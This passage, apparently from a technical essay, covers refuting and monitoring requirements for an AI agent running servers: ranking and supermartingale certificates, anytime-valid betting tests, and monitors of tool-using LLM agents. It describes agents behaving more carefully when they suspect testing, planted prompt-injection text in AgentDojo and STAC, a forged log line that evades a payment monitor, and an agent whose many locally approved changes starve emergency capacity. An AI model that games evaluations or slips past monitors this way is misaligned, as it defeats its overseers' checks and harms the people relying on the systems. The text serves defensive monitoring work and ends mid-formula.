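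One of their examples, applied to the servers, requires a full backup within the first 10 hours and no permanent data loss within the first 20. Without assumptions, a monitor cannot confirm this until hour 20 has passed. If data loss cannot happen in the first hour or within 10 hours of a backup, the monitor can confirm the requirement at hour 10, provided the agent makes a backup then and has lost no data. Under the same assumption, backups at hours 0 and 10 are enough to confirm it even if the monitor cannot see data loss.

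Suppose the monitor can see data loss, answers "satisfied" at hour 10, and then observes a loss at hour 15. Under the definition of Cimatti and colleagues, the answer becomes "out of model", not "violated", because the log no longer fits the assumption. But the loss refutes the requirement without any assumption. The company should therefore run a second monitor that uses no model, to catch violations that the log alone can prove.

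An "out of model" verdict has the same limits as any other refutation, because a log can contradict a model only if it is a bad prefix for the set $M$. Suppose the model assumes that some restart attempt always succeeds eventually. This is a liveness assumption, so no finite number of failed attempts can contradict it. A company that relies on it to prove recovery has moved the unrefutable claim from the requirement into the model. It would be better to assume that one of the first five attempts succeeds, because five failures would contradict that.

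Software verification has long needed ways to check assumptions after deployment. In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out that a proof about a software component usually assumes something about its environment, and that nobody can check this assumption until the environment is fixed. They add monitors for these assumptions and also verify the monitors, because the library that passes inputs to the component may change the inputs' format. Without this verification, an alarm might not correspond to a real violation of the assumption.

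Some departures from a model matter more than others. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) considers sets of states that, according to the model, the system can never leave. If such a set is safe, the model guarantees that the system will stay safe forever once it enters, and a single step out of the set puts that guarantee in doubt. The paper's monitor scores how well a model predicts each next state and can give more weight to such steps. For the company, any incident in read-only mode would be one.

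A model that only assigns probabilities to steps is harder to contradict, since an unlikely log may be due to chance. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) test such models statistically in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*.

### Proving what no log can refute

A world model can also be used to prove that every run it allows meets a requirement. Checking endless runs one by one is impossible, so the proof uses a *certificate*, a function that assigns a number to every state and satisfies an inequality at every step.

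For the recovery requirement, the certificate is a *ranking function* $f$. It assigns a positive whole number to every state in which the service is down. At every step from such a state, either the service comes back or

$$f(\text{next}) \le f(\text{now}) - 1.$$

A positive whole number cannot fall forever, so an outage that begins in state $s$ ends within $f(s)$ steps. Suppose the service comes back once all of the company's machines are running, and a recovery program restarts one machine per step. Then $f$ can be the number of machines still to restart, and an outage that affects 40 machines ends within 40 steps. If the company keeps adding machines, outages may get longer without limit, so no single deadline covers them all, but the proof still shows that each one ends.

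For the rate limit, the certificate is a *potential* $V$, which assigns a number of at least 0 to every state and satisfies

$$c + V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now}) \le r$$

at every step, where $c$ is the cost of that step. We can think of $V$ as saved-up allowance. A clean step may add at most $r$ to it, and an incident must use up at least $1 - r$. Let $s_0$ be the starting state and $s_n$ the state after $n$ steps. If we add the inequalities for the first $n$ steps, all the values of $V$ in between cancel, which leaves

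$$C_n \le rn + V(s_0) - V(s_n) \le rn + V(s_0).$$

The potential therefore proves that the run meets an allowance rule with rate $r$ and reserve $V(s_0)$, which is stronger than the limit on the upper average and implies it.

Take an agent that can perform only harmless read-only steps for 999 steps after each incident. Let $k$ be the number of steps since the last incident, and start with $k = 999$, since the first step may already cause one. The limit is $r = 0.001$, and the potential is

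$$V(k) = 0.001 \cdot \min(k, 999).$$

The model allows three kinds of step:

- A clean step with $k < 999$ raises $V$ by 0.001 and costs nothing, so the left side of the inequality is $0 + 0.001 = 0.001$.
- A clean step with $k \ge 999$ leaves $V$ at 0.999, so the left side is 0.
- An incident is possible only with $k \ge 999$. It resets $k$ to 0, so the left side is $1 + 0 - 0.999 = 0.001$.

The total number of incidents in the first $n$ steps satisfies $C_n \le 0.001n + 0.999$ for every $n$, so the long-run average is at most 1 incident per 1,000 steps. An agent that causes incidents as often as it can, at steps 1, 1,001, 2,001 and so on, reaches this bound exactly at each incident.

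Finding a potential for a finite model is a standard computation. Boker and colleagues use Johnson's algorithm, a method for finding shortest paths, in one of their proofs, and the same algorithm yields $V$. Give each step the weight $r - c$. If no cycle has an average cost above $r$, no cycle has a negative total weight. The algorithm can then compute a number $h$ for every state such that

$$(r - c) + h(\text{now}) - h(\text{next}) \ge 0$$

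at every step. This is the inequality for a potential with $V = h$, and adding a constant makes all the values non-negative. Conversely, if the system can reach a cycle with an average above $r$, it can repeat that cycle forever and break the limit, so no potential exists. For a finite model, then, a potential exists exactly when every run meets the limit.

In an infinite model, a run can meet the limit without having a potential. One example is the run of the agent whose bursts of incidents keep growing. A potential would give that run a finite reserve at the rate 0.001, and no such reserve exists.

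### Monitoring the premises of a proof

All these proofs assume the world model is right. If it is wrong, a certificate may fail on the real system. The company can check for this while the agent works, because the step inequality is itself a safety requirement, and if one step breaks it, no later step can undo the violation. A monitor can therefore refute a premise of the proof from a single step, even if no log can refute the requirement the proof was about.

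Suppose the read-only lock fails and the agent causes an incident 500 steps after the previous one. The left side of the inequality is then

$$1 + V(0) - V(500) = 1 - 0.5 = 0.5,$$

which is far above 0.001. The company now knows that its model is wrong, because the model did not allow this step. But the agent may never cause another incident, in which case its long-run average is 0.

We can even calculate how much a broken inequality affects the bound. The excess of this step over the limit is 0.499. If $E_n$ is the sum of all such excesses in the first $n$ steps, adding the inequalities as before gives

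$$C_n \le rn + V(s_0) + E_n.$$

If the inequality fails only finitely often, $E_n$ stops growing and the long-run average is still at most $r$. The same bound holds even if the inequality keeps failing, as long as $E_n/n$ goes to 0. The company could therefore treat the first failure as a reason to repair the lock, and react more strongly if the excesses keep adding up.

The ranking function for outages allows a similarly early alarm. If 40 machines are down and a minute passes without a restart, $f$ has not fallen. The monitor can report this after one minute, although the service may still come back later.

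The company also learns more from a silent monitor if the monitor checks the certificate's step inequality rather than the rate limit itself. If that monitor stayed silent forever, the run would meet the rate limit. After $n$ silent steps, the company knows that the allowance rule has held so far, but not that the inequality holds in states the system has yet to visit.

A monitor can look further ahead by checking nearby states before the system reaches them. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) does this for certificates that are neural networks. Verifying such a certificate for all possible states in advance often takes too much computation, so the paper's monitor verifies it during operation, for the region that the system could enter within a limited time. The monitor does not need access to the program that controls the system.

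### Certificates that hold only on average

If each restart attempt succeeds only with some probability, no ranking function can decrease at every step. Researchers then use *supermartingale certificates*, whose value has to decrease, or at least not increase, only in expectation. A single increase therefore no longer contradicts the certificate.

Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) developed the first monitors for these certificates in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*. They illustrate the problem with a robot that starts at a distance of 10 from its target and stops at a distance of 1. At each step, it moves 0.01 forwards with probability 3/4 or slips back 0.01 with probability 1/4. The certificate is the robot's distance from the target, which falls by 0.005 per step in expectation. This proves that the robot arrives with probability 1.

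Now suppose that a slope between distances 7 and 3 makes slips more likely, up to a probability of 1/2 at the steepest point. The distance no longer falls by 0.005 in expectation on the slope, so the certificate's condition fails there. But as with the broken lock, the proof's conclusion is still true, and the robot arrives with probability 1. From anywhere on the slope, it has some small chance of moving forwards at every step until it reaches the target, and it keeps getting new chances. Arrival would become impossible only if a slip were certain at some point on the way.

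To detect such failures, the monitor bets against the certificate with imaginary capital, starting with 1. Before each step it chooses a stake between 0 and 1. For the robot, a slip scores $3/4$ and a forward step scores $-1/4$, and the monitor then multiplies its capital by 1 plus the stake times the score. With a stake of 1/2, a slip multiplies the capital by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. If slips have probability 1/4, as in the model, the expected factor is 1, so the capital does not grow on average. If half of all steps were slips, the capital would typically pass 20 after a little over 30 steps.

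The monitor raises an alarm when its capital reaches 20. Giacobbe and colleagues prove that if the certificate is valid, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most 1/20, however long the monitor runs. An alarm is therefore strong evidence against the certificate but does not strictly refute it. Other thresholds give other error rates.

Their experiments show that the lack of an alarm is weaker evidence. In a simulated building whose heating had lost 12% of its effect, the best monitor, which gave more weight to past observations from similar states, raised an alarm in all 50 runs, after a median of 732 observations. A monitor that weighted all past observations equally and one that favoured recent observations raised no alarm in any run. In a simulated system of water tanks, the condition failed at only about 5.5% of the observations, and none of the three monitors raised an alarm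 in 50 runs. When the researchers weakened a feedback controller by 5%, the condition failed at every step, but each monitor raised an alarm in fewer than half of the runs because the effect was too small to stand out from normal variation.

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, apply a similar betting method to certificates for safety requirements. A *barrier certificate* $B$ is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise in expectation. If these conditions hold, a system that starts in state $x_0$ stays safe forever with probability at least $1 - B(x_0)$. For example, if $B(x_0) = 0.02$, that probability is at least 98%. In their setting, both the certificate and the controller are learned, so the conditions may fail on the real system even if they seemed to hold on the training data.

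An alarm about the certificate can come before the system enters an unsafe state. Cao and colleagues stress that the alarm means the certificate has lost statistical support, not that the system is about to become unsafe. They tested their monitor on a robot policy that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The monitor, combined with a predefined intervention after each alarm, reduced the number of unsafe runs. Evaluating the certificate and the monitor took 0.43 milliseconds per step.

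## Refuting a rate with probability assumptions

If the company restates its rate limit as a claim about probabilities, it can test the limit with the same kind of bet that tests a certificate. Whether observations can refute such a claim is an old problem in the philosophy of science. Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, faced it in the 1930s.

On one common reading, "the probability of an incident is 0.001" means that the share of steps with an incident approaches 0.001 as the run goes on. This is a claim about a long-run average, so no finite log contradicts it. Popper preferred a definition of probability that did not use limits, but finite logs still could not contradict a probability claim, because the usual formulas give every finite log some chance of occurring. A fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row. Seeing such streaks often would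 not refute the coin's fairness either, since together they form one longer improbable record.

Popper saw that without some restriction, probabilities could explain anything. Someone could even call the law of gravity a lucky streak in random motion, provided the universe lasts long enough. He proposed a rule of method: scientists should never attribute a regularity they can reproduce at will to an accumulation of accidents. Under this rule, a single freak log does not refute the company's claim, but the company has to give the claim up if it can rerun the agent and repeatedly gets three times the permitted rate.

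The rule still needs a cut-off for what counts as "too improbable". Popper argued that the exact cut-off matters little in large samples. If the company neglects chances below 1 in 1,000, it rejects an incident probability of 0.001 per step after seeing 22 incidents in 10,000 steps. If it neglects only chances below 1 in a million, it needs 29 incidents to reject it. Over 10 million steps, the two cut-offs lead to rejection at nearly the same observed rates, about 1.03 and 1.05 incidents per 1,000 steps.

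Statistical tests use an explicit cut-off. *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016) describes the basic procedure, which is to name, before the trial, an event that has negligible probability under the hypothesis, and to reject the hypothesis if that event happens. The event must be named in advance because every detailed log is improbable. If the probability of an incident is 0.001 per step, a log of 10,000 steps with 10 incidents is ordinary, but the probability of incidents at exactly those 10 steps is below $10^{-34}$.

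The procedure relies on Cournot's principle, which connects probabilities to actual events. Under its strong form, a very improbable event named in advance will not happen on a given trial. Under its weak form, such events are merely rare over many trials. According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), estimating a probability from an observed frequency requires the strong form, since we assume that what usually happens has happened in this case. The company has a single log, so it makes that assumption too.

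### A test for every step

Suppose the claim is that the probability of an incident at the next step is at most 0.001, whatever has happened so far. The monitor again starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets as if the probability were 0.003. An incident multiplies the capital by $0.003/0.001 = 3$, and a clean step multiplies it by $0.997/0.999$, or about 0.998.

If the true probability at the next step is $p$, the expected factor is

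$$3p + \frac{0.997}{0.999}(1-p),$$

which is exactly 1 at $p = 0.001$ and smaller below that. So if the claim is true, the capital never grows on average. After $n$ steps with $k$ incidents it is

$$W_n = 3^k\left(\frac{0.997}{0.999}\right)^{n-k}.$$

This number is also the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the log at a rate of 0.003 divided by its probability at 0.001.

| Incidents in 10,000 steps | Capital | Chance of ever reaching this capital if the claim is true |
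|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | No useful limit |
| 20 | 7 | At most 1 in 7 |
| 25 | 1,760 | At most 1 in 1,760 |
| 30 | 430,000 | At most 1 in 430,000 |

The last column follows from Ville's inequality: if the claim is true, the probability that the capital ever reaches a level $a$ is at most $1/a$. To see why, suppose the monitor stops betting as soon as its capital reaches $a$. Its expected capital is still at most 1. If it reached $a$ with a probability above $1/a$, that outcome alone would make the expectation greater than 1.

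So if a log has 30 incidents in 10,000 steps, either the claim is false or something happened that had a chance of at most 1 in 430,000. The probability that the claim is true is a different number, because it also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand. A company that accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm can act much earlier, when the capital reaches 20. If the incidents come at regular intervals, the capital reaches 20 at the seventh incident, around step 2,330.

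The word "ever" makes the test suitable for monitoring. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) observes that teams watch a reliability dashboard and ship the agent when the number looks good enough. An ordinary test controls the error for one look at a sample size chosen beforehand, so somebody who repeats it after every step will eventually reject a true claim. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods that remain valid whenever and for whatever reason the analyst stops. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies them to audits in which the auditor picks each test case based on earlier results.

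This freedom weakens the evidence somewhat. If the company had committed to checking only once, at step 10,000, the chance of 30 or more incidents at a probability of 0.001 per step would be about 1 in 4 million. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a company that fixes a last step in advance can raise the alarm at a lower capital for the same error rate. The company can still stop earlier, but it may lose the guarantee if it monitors past the fixed step.

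Ville's inequality also lets the company use the highest capital reached so far, even if the capital has since fallen. But *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) warns that the inequality does not permit changing the later experiment or the bets midway. The monitor may adapt its bets to earlier observations if it follows a rule fixed in advance and sets each bet before the step it concerns.

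The choice of 0.003 also matters, because a bet on 0.003 tends to gain money only if the true rate is above about 1.8 incidents per 1,000 steps. An agent with a rate of 1.5 breaks the claim, but this bet tends to lose money against it. A bet on 0.0015 would typically reach 20 after about 28,000 steps. If the company divides its starting capital equally between the two bets, its total is at least half of what the better bet alone would have reached, and the alarm for this agent comes at about step 34,000.

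### What a clean log supports

To gather evidence that the agent is good enough, the company tests the opposite claim, that the probability of an incident is at least 0.001 at every step. If this claim is true, the chance of $n$ steps in a row without an incident is at most $0.999^n$, which falls below 5% at $n = 2{,}995$. After about 3,000 steps without an incident, the company can therefore reject the claim at 95% confidence. If it assumes that the probability is the same at every step, it can conclude that the rate is below 1 per 1,000.

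A bet that the agent never causes an incident gives the same number. Each clean step multiplies the capital by $1/0.999$, and the capital passes 20 at step 2,995, so the company did not have to choose this sample size in advance. But a single incident reduces the capital to zero, and no later record can restore it. A bet on a probability of 0.0003 can recover from incidents. It needs about 4,280 clean steps to reach 20, plus about 1,720 more for each incident.

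These tests concern incidents of a known kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses bets to put an upper limit on the probability of failures that testing has not yet revealed. This limit can be wrong because the capital crosses its threshold by chance, with probability at most $a$, or because a condition that the bets rely on fails, with probability at most $\delta$. The total risk of error is therefore at most $a + \delta$.

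### What the test refutes

The log with 30 incidents is evidence against the claim that the probability of an incident was at most 0.001 at every step. It does not show which steps had a higher probability, or that the probability will stay above 0.001, so the run may still meet the original rate limit.

If the claim is true, so that every step's probability given the past is at most 0.001, then the upper long-run average is within the limit of 1 per 1,000 with probability 1. The converse does not hold, so the claim is a stricter substitute for the limit, like a window or an allowance rule, except that a log can only make the claim very implausible, not refute it. Rejecting the claim supports a forecast of the long-run average only if the company assumes that the agent will go on as before.

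The words "given the past" are necessary too. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being installed faultily, in which case it causes an incident at every step, and that otherwise it never causes any. Before installation, the probability of an incident at any given step is exactly 0.001. But after the first incident, every later step is certain to have one. If the installation is faulty, the capital triples at every step and passes 430,000 at step 12. It therefore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching that level, far above the 1 in 430,000 that Ville's inequality would allow. This does not contradict the inequality, because the claim it assumes is false for this agent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* makes the same distinction for tests of whether an agent succeeds often enough.

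Several things can break the step from a test result to a judgement about the agent:

- *Drift.* After 10,000 clean steps, the capital in the bet on 0.003 has shrunk to about two billionths. If the agent then starts to cause 3 incidents per 1,000 steps, the capital takes about 17,700 steps to reach 20, instead of about 2,300 from a fresh start. The company can start a new bet at regular intervals, but every new bet brings its own risk of a false alarm.
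- *Model updates.* Evidence about the old version says nothing certain about the new one. Even without an update, a certificate can outlast the behaviour that earned it. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* tested this on its own software, where an agent that had been certified as reliable kept its certificate through 340 consecutive failures.
- *Selective logging.* If the log leaves out half of the incidents, a true rate of 3 per 1,000 looks like 1.5, and the bet on 0.003 tends to lose. Choosing among complete logs is just as misleading. A supplier with 100 copies of an agent that causes 2 incidents per 1,000 steps has about a 22% chance that at least one copy starts with 2,995 clean steps. If the supplier shows the company only that log, the 95% confidence means nothing.
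- *Different behaviour under test.* Current language models can often recognise that someone is evaluating them. An agent that is more careful when it suspects a test can earn a clean record on staged tasks and still cause too many incidents on the company's servers.

### Caps on the expected total

Probability also changes what a cap means. In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent learns to earn rewards while keeping its costs within limits. The limit usually applies to the *expected* total cost, which is the average over all the runs the agent and its surroundings could produce, each weighted by its probability.

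Suppose the company requires an expected total of at most 50 incidents. An agent that causes no incidents with probability 99% and 4,000 with probability 1% has an expected total of 40, so it meets the requirement even though 4,000 incidents is 80 times the cap.

That run does not refute the requirement, and neither does any other single run, because its probability could always be small enough to keep the expectation below 50. The 51st incident, which settles the matter for an ordinary cap, is almost no evidence here. But the requirement does limit how often very bad runs can occur. By Markov's inequality,

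$$P(\text{total} \ge t) \le \frac{50}{t}.$$

The chance of a total of 1,000 or more is therefore at most 5%, so the company can reject the requirement at that error rate when the 1,000th incident occurs. It can check the running total continuously, because that total never falls.

Several runs can provide stronger evidence. Suppose the company deploys one copy of the agent after another and bets half of its capital on each. A run with total $C$ multiplies the capital by $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot C/50$. If each copy's expected total, given the earlier runs, is at most 50, this factor is at most 1 on average. If every copy causes 100 incidents, the factor is 1.5 and the capital passes 20 after the eighth run.

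A company that cares about the individual run can limit the probability of exceeding 50 incidents. If it capped only the expected total, Markov's inequality would guarantee a probability of at most 1% only with a cap of 0.51 or lower.

### Testing a whole model

A world model assigns probabilities to many kinds of steps, and a monitor can test all these probabilities together. In *Alignment Monitoring*, Henzinger and colleagues do this by scoring the model's forecast of each next state with two standard scoring rules. One of them, the Brier score, ranges from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome.

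At each step, the monitor reports an interval for the model's average expected score so far. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, every interval in an endless run contains the average it estimates. The intervals apply only to past forecasts, because without assumptions about the environment, a good record does not guarantee good forecasts later.

A second version compares two models. Henzinger and colleagues tested it on eight small systems from a standard collection for probabilistic verification, comparing the true model of each system with corrupted ones. When they inverted the probabilities, so that rare steps became common, the monitor identified the true model as better after 29 to 52 observations on average. With milder random errors, it needed 71 to 105 observations in five of the systems and reached no decision within 1,000 steps in the other three. Each update took about a quarter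 of a millisecond, even with a million possible outcomes.

Such a monitor is less suited to the server agent, whose incidents are rare. If the true probability of an incident is 0.003, a forecast of 0.001 has an expected Brier score only 0.000008 worse than the correct forecast. Detecting this difference would require a far longer log than the bet on incidents does.

Kurečka and colleagues bet against models directly. They point out that a model learned from data is almost certainly a little wrong, so we learn nothing new from an alarm against its exact probabilities. Their models therefore give ranges of probabilities, and a bet has to be fair for every probability in the range. The claim "at most 0.001" is a range of this kind. They also prove that, for the models they consider, every monitor with a guaranteed false-alarm rate can be matched by a betting monitor that has the same guarantee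 and raises its alarm no later.

How soon the monitor raises an alarm depends on what it bets on. In one of their examples, an agent moves along a line, and in the model each move succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85. Wind actually raises the probability to 0.95 for moves to the right and lowers it to 0.55 for moves to the left. The agent chooses left 90% of the time.

| What the monitor bets on | Average steps until the alarm |
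|---|---|
| The true probabilities, known in advance | About 130 |
| The agent's position, with a rule learned along the way | About 350 |
| How well the outcomes fit the model's forecasts | About 1,200 |
| Every kind of move from every position, learned separately | About 2,100 |

If the agent instead chooses left and right equally often, the monitor in the third row cannot detect the wind, because the errors in the two directions cancel out. The company could likewise miss a problem if its agent causes more incidents than predicted during updates and fewer during restarts, because the overall rate may look right.

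In the main experiments, Kurečka and colleagues studied 925 combinations of systems, errors and models, with 300 runs of 10,000 steps for each system. They permitted a false-alarm rate of 5%, and every monitor stayed below it in the 148 cases where the model was correct. Their new monitor missed 5.0% of the runs in which a monitor that knew the true probabilities raised an alarm. A version of the forecast-scoring monitor missed 15.8% of those runs, and a monitor that learned each transition separately missed 21.5%.

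### Learning to meet a requirement

All these tests judge an agent that already exists. A company may also want an agent to learn, from limited practice, how to meet a requirement with the highest possible probability. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) asked for which temporal logic requirements such learning can be guaranteed.

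The guarantee is defined for a chosen margin $\varepsilon$ and error probability $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent must find, after a limited number of practice steps, a way of acting whose probability of meeting the requirement is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. That number may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities. Yang and colleagues proved that such a guarantee is possible exactly when some fixed finite number of steps is always enough to decide whether the requirement is met.

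A simple case shows the difficulty. Suppose the service is down and the agent has two repair commands, which usually do nothing. With a small probability $p$, one of them brings the service back permanently and the other wipes the disks. The agent can practise on copies of the server, but it doesn't know which command is which. Until it has seen one of the rare outcomes, it can only guess. To choose correctly with probability at least $1-\delta$ whichever command is the right one, it needs at least

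$$\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

attempts. With $\delta = 0.1$, this is about 1,600 attempts if $p$ is 1 in 1,000 and 1.6 million if $p$ is 1 in a million. Since $p$ may be smaller still, no number of attempts fixed in advance is enough. Yang and colleagues also ran existing learning algorithms on a problem of this form. The amount of practice needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as they lowered $p$ from 0.1 to 0.001.

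The requirement "never wipe the disks" has the same problem, although a log would show any violation, so a requirement can be refutable without being learnable in this sense. Such a guarantee is possible for the trial-period limit of 10 incidents in the first 1,000 steps, but not for the company's cap of 50 incidents. The theorem does not cover the rate limit, because temporal logic cannot express it. But Yang and colleagues note that learning algorithms for long-run average rewards also offer guarantees only under extra assumptions about the environment.

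One such assumption is a known lower limit on the probability of any possible step. In the repair example, the company could work out how much practice is enough if it knew that $p$ is at least 1 in 1,000. Another option is an algorithm that outputs the best margin it can guarantee after a given amount of practice, though that margin may be 1, which guarantees nothing.

The company can also change the objective. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, considered objectives that give each run a numerical score instead of a yes or no. They proved that learning with a guarantee is possible if, for every margin, some finite number of initial steps determines the score to within that margin. It is also possible if a program can compute the score to any accuracy while reading the run, because the program can read only finitely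 many steps for each approximation. The guarantee requires only that some limit on the practice exists, not that the limit grow slowly. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an objective that meets neither may still be learnable.

The discounted number of incidents meets both conditions. With a discount factor of 0.999, the first 6,904 steps determine it to within 1 incident. The long-run average meets neither condition, because no finite number of initial steps affects it. If the company switches to the discounted count to get this guarantee, it will give little weight to incidents in the distant future. An agent that caused an incident at every step after step 6,904 would add at most 1 to its discounted total.

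## Checking a deployed AI system

A 51st incident can refute the company's cap only if someone has recognised all 51 as incidents, recorded them, attributed them to this agent, and kept either the records or their total. Checking a limit per hour or per day also requires the time of each incident. If any of this is missing, the log may not be enough to refute a requirement that is refutable in theory.

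Determining which incidents the agent caused is often the hardest part. Suppose the log shows 60 incidents on the company's servers. It links 45 to the agent and 5 to an employee, and leaves 10 unexplained. The agent has then caused between 45 and 55 incidents, so the log doesn't show whether the agent exceeded the cap of 50. The log refutes the cap only once it links more than 50 incidents to the agent.

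Delegation makes this worse. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi and Karim, 2026) points out that under A2A, a widely used protocol for communication between agents, an agent can identify only its immediate caller. The server agent might ask a second agent to free some disk space, and the second might ask a third, which deletes the customer database. The third agent's log would then name the second agent, not the server agent, as the source of the request.

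The cap also has to specify what counts as "the agent". If the company installs an updated version after 40 incidents and restarts the count, the two versions can cause 90 incidents without either exceeding 50. Ten copies with a cap of 50 each can cause 500 in total.

### A monitor on recorded runs

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested how much a monitor can do with existing logs by replaying recorded runs from published benchmarks through MonPoly, a monitor for temporal logic. In one benchmark, AgentDojo, an agent works on a routine task while its emails or files contain planted text meant to redirect it. Another, STAC, consists of chains of tool calls that look harmless one by one but end in a harmful step.

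The monitor checked five rules, each requiring approval before one kind of action: deleting something, disabling a protection, making a payment, sending data, or changing a device's settings. All five are safety requirements, because a violation, such as an unapproved payment, happens at a definite step.

| Recorded runs | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
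| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the monitor raised an alarm before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it did so at that call. Half of the early alarms came at most one call before it. The study did not test how an agent would behave if a monitor blocked its calls.

The false alarms occur because the logs contain almost no approvals. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains one, and only 6 of the 483 STAC chains do. On the AgentDojo logs, the rule "no payment without an earlier approval" therefore forbids every payment, and the researchers note that a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the monitor flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks but also 79.2% of the ordinary runs.

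The AgentDojo user sends one message at the start and has no later chance to approve anything, so an extra field in the log would not have helped. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, the agent has to ask before it changes a booking or an order. Users gave explicit permission before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs. A company that wants to monitor approvals therefore has to give people a chance to approve.

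A rule that uses more of the log can be more precise. The researchers also tried flagging a transfer only if the payee does not appear in earlier account data. Compared with flagging every transfer, this reduced false alarms in the banking tasks from 44% to 24%, but also lowered detection from 79.2% to 70.0%.

But an attacker can write to the log too. When one planted line listed the attacker's account like a known payee, the rule stopped flagging 94% of the runs it had flagged before. After the researchers changed the rule to accept only values returned by the agent's own lookups, the planted line no longer worked, and the other results stayed the same. Without an attack, the two versions of the rule give identical verdicts, so a company that tests only on ordinary logs can't tell which one it has.

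### Limits per hour without timestamps

The three attack benchmarks in the study record the order of events but not the time of each step. Their logs are enough to check a rule such as "approval before payment" but not a limit on how much may happen in six hours.

A log that lists restarts in order but without times cannot refute a rule that allows at most 2 restarts in any 6 hours. However many restarts it lists, they could have come 7 hours apart, and then no 6-hour stretch would contain more than one. Nor can a log without times refute a 60-minute deadline for ending an outage, because the entries "down" and "up" could be a minute or a month apart.

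The researchers could therefore test such a limit only on logs they had written themselves. When the limit was two actions in 6 hours and a log had actions at hours 0, 2 and 5, the monitor raised an alarm at the third action. It raised no alarm when the actions were more than 6 hours apart.

Inaccurate clocks cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose each recorded time may be off by up to 5 minutes, and the third restart appears 5 hours 55 minutes after the first. The true gap is between 5 hours 45 minutes and 6 hours 5 minutes, so the record doesn't prove that the agent broke the limit. It would do so only if the recorded gap were at most 5 hours 50 minutes.

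A limit counted in steps can be checked without a clock, but the log must include the clean steps or at least number them. When the researchers converted the recorded runs for MonPoly, they dropped every step that none of the rules mentioned. That is harmless for a rule that looks for an approval at any earlier time, but with the limit of 1 incident in any 1,000 steps, two incidents 5,000 steps apart would end up next to each other and seem to break the limit.

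The study proposes twelve fields for every log entry: the time, the acting agent, the tool, the action, the object, the recipient, the source of the data, an approval number, a session number, the state before the action, the state after it, and how far the source can be trusted. None of these fields records cost, so a company with a cap on costs would have to add one that does, or work out the cost from the states before and after the action.

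### Steps that pass and totals that fail

Some companies check each action separately instead of keeping a total. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a leak this can miss. An agent opens a confidential certificate, puts part of its contents into a note, and emails the note to an outsider. A monitor has to connect the email to the earlier read to recognise it as a leak.

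Even if a monitor recognises every harmful step, a system can stay within a limit on the share of harmful steps and still cause harm in many runs. Yu and colleagues tested this on 984 recorded AgentDojo runs for each of two small language models. One of their methods stops a run before any action that looks too risky, with the risk threshold set to keep the average share of harmful steps within a limit. This method counts only the first harmful step in each run.

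| Model | Permitted share of harmful steps | Actual share | Runs that caused harm | Runs that caused harm without any check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 5% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 10% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 | 5% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3 | 10% | 4.4% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

The method's guarantee held in all four cases, yet in three of them as many runs caused harm as with no check. Longer runs can make the average share of harmful steps arbitrarily small compared with the share of runs that cause harm. If every run has 20 steps and only the last step is ever harmful, in 40% of runs, the average share of harmful steps is only 2%. The server agent's rate limit has the same weakness for a company that cares whether a whole job causes an incident. If each step of a 1,000-step migration independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an incident, the migration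 has a 63% chance of causing at least one.

Lotfi and Karim describe a case in which no single step is harmful. An agent that schedules traffic on a 5G network gradually gives lower priority to the part reserved for emergency services. Every change passes its local check, but that part of the network misses its recovery deadline. The example is hypothetical, but arithmetic shows how it could happen. If a check allows any change that cuts the emergency services' current capacity by at most 5%, ten 5% cuts leave them with about 60% of their original capacity. To catch this, a monitor has to store the original capacity and when the shortfall began.

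### Three ways to keep a budget

Several recent systems keep a running total of harm or risk and use it to determine whether an agent may continue, but they differ in what they add up.

G-CARB gives every proposed action a risk score between 0 and 1 and stops the run before the first action whose score exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, Yu and colleagues replay $n$ recorded runs. For each possible threshold, they count the number $H$ of runs that would still have caused a harm from a fixed list before being stopped. They then pick the highest threshold with

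$$\frac{1+H}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

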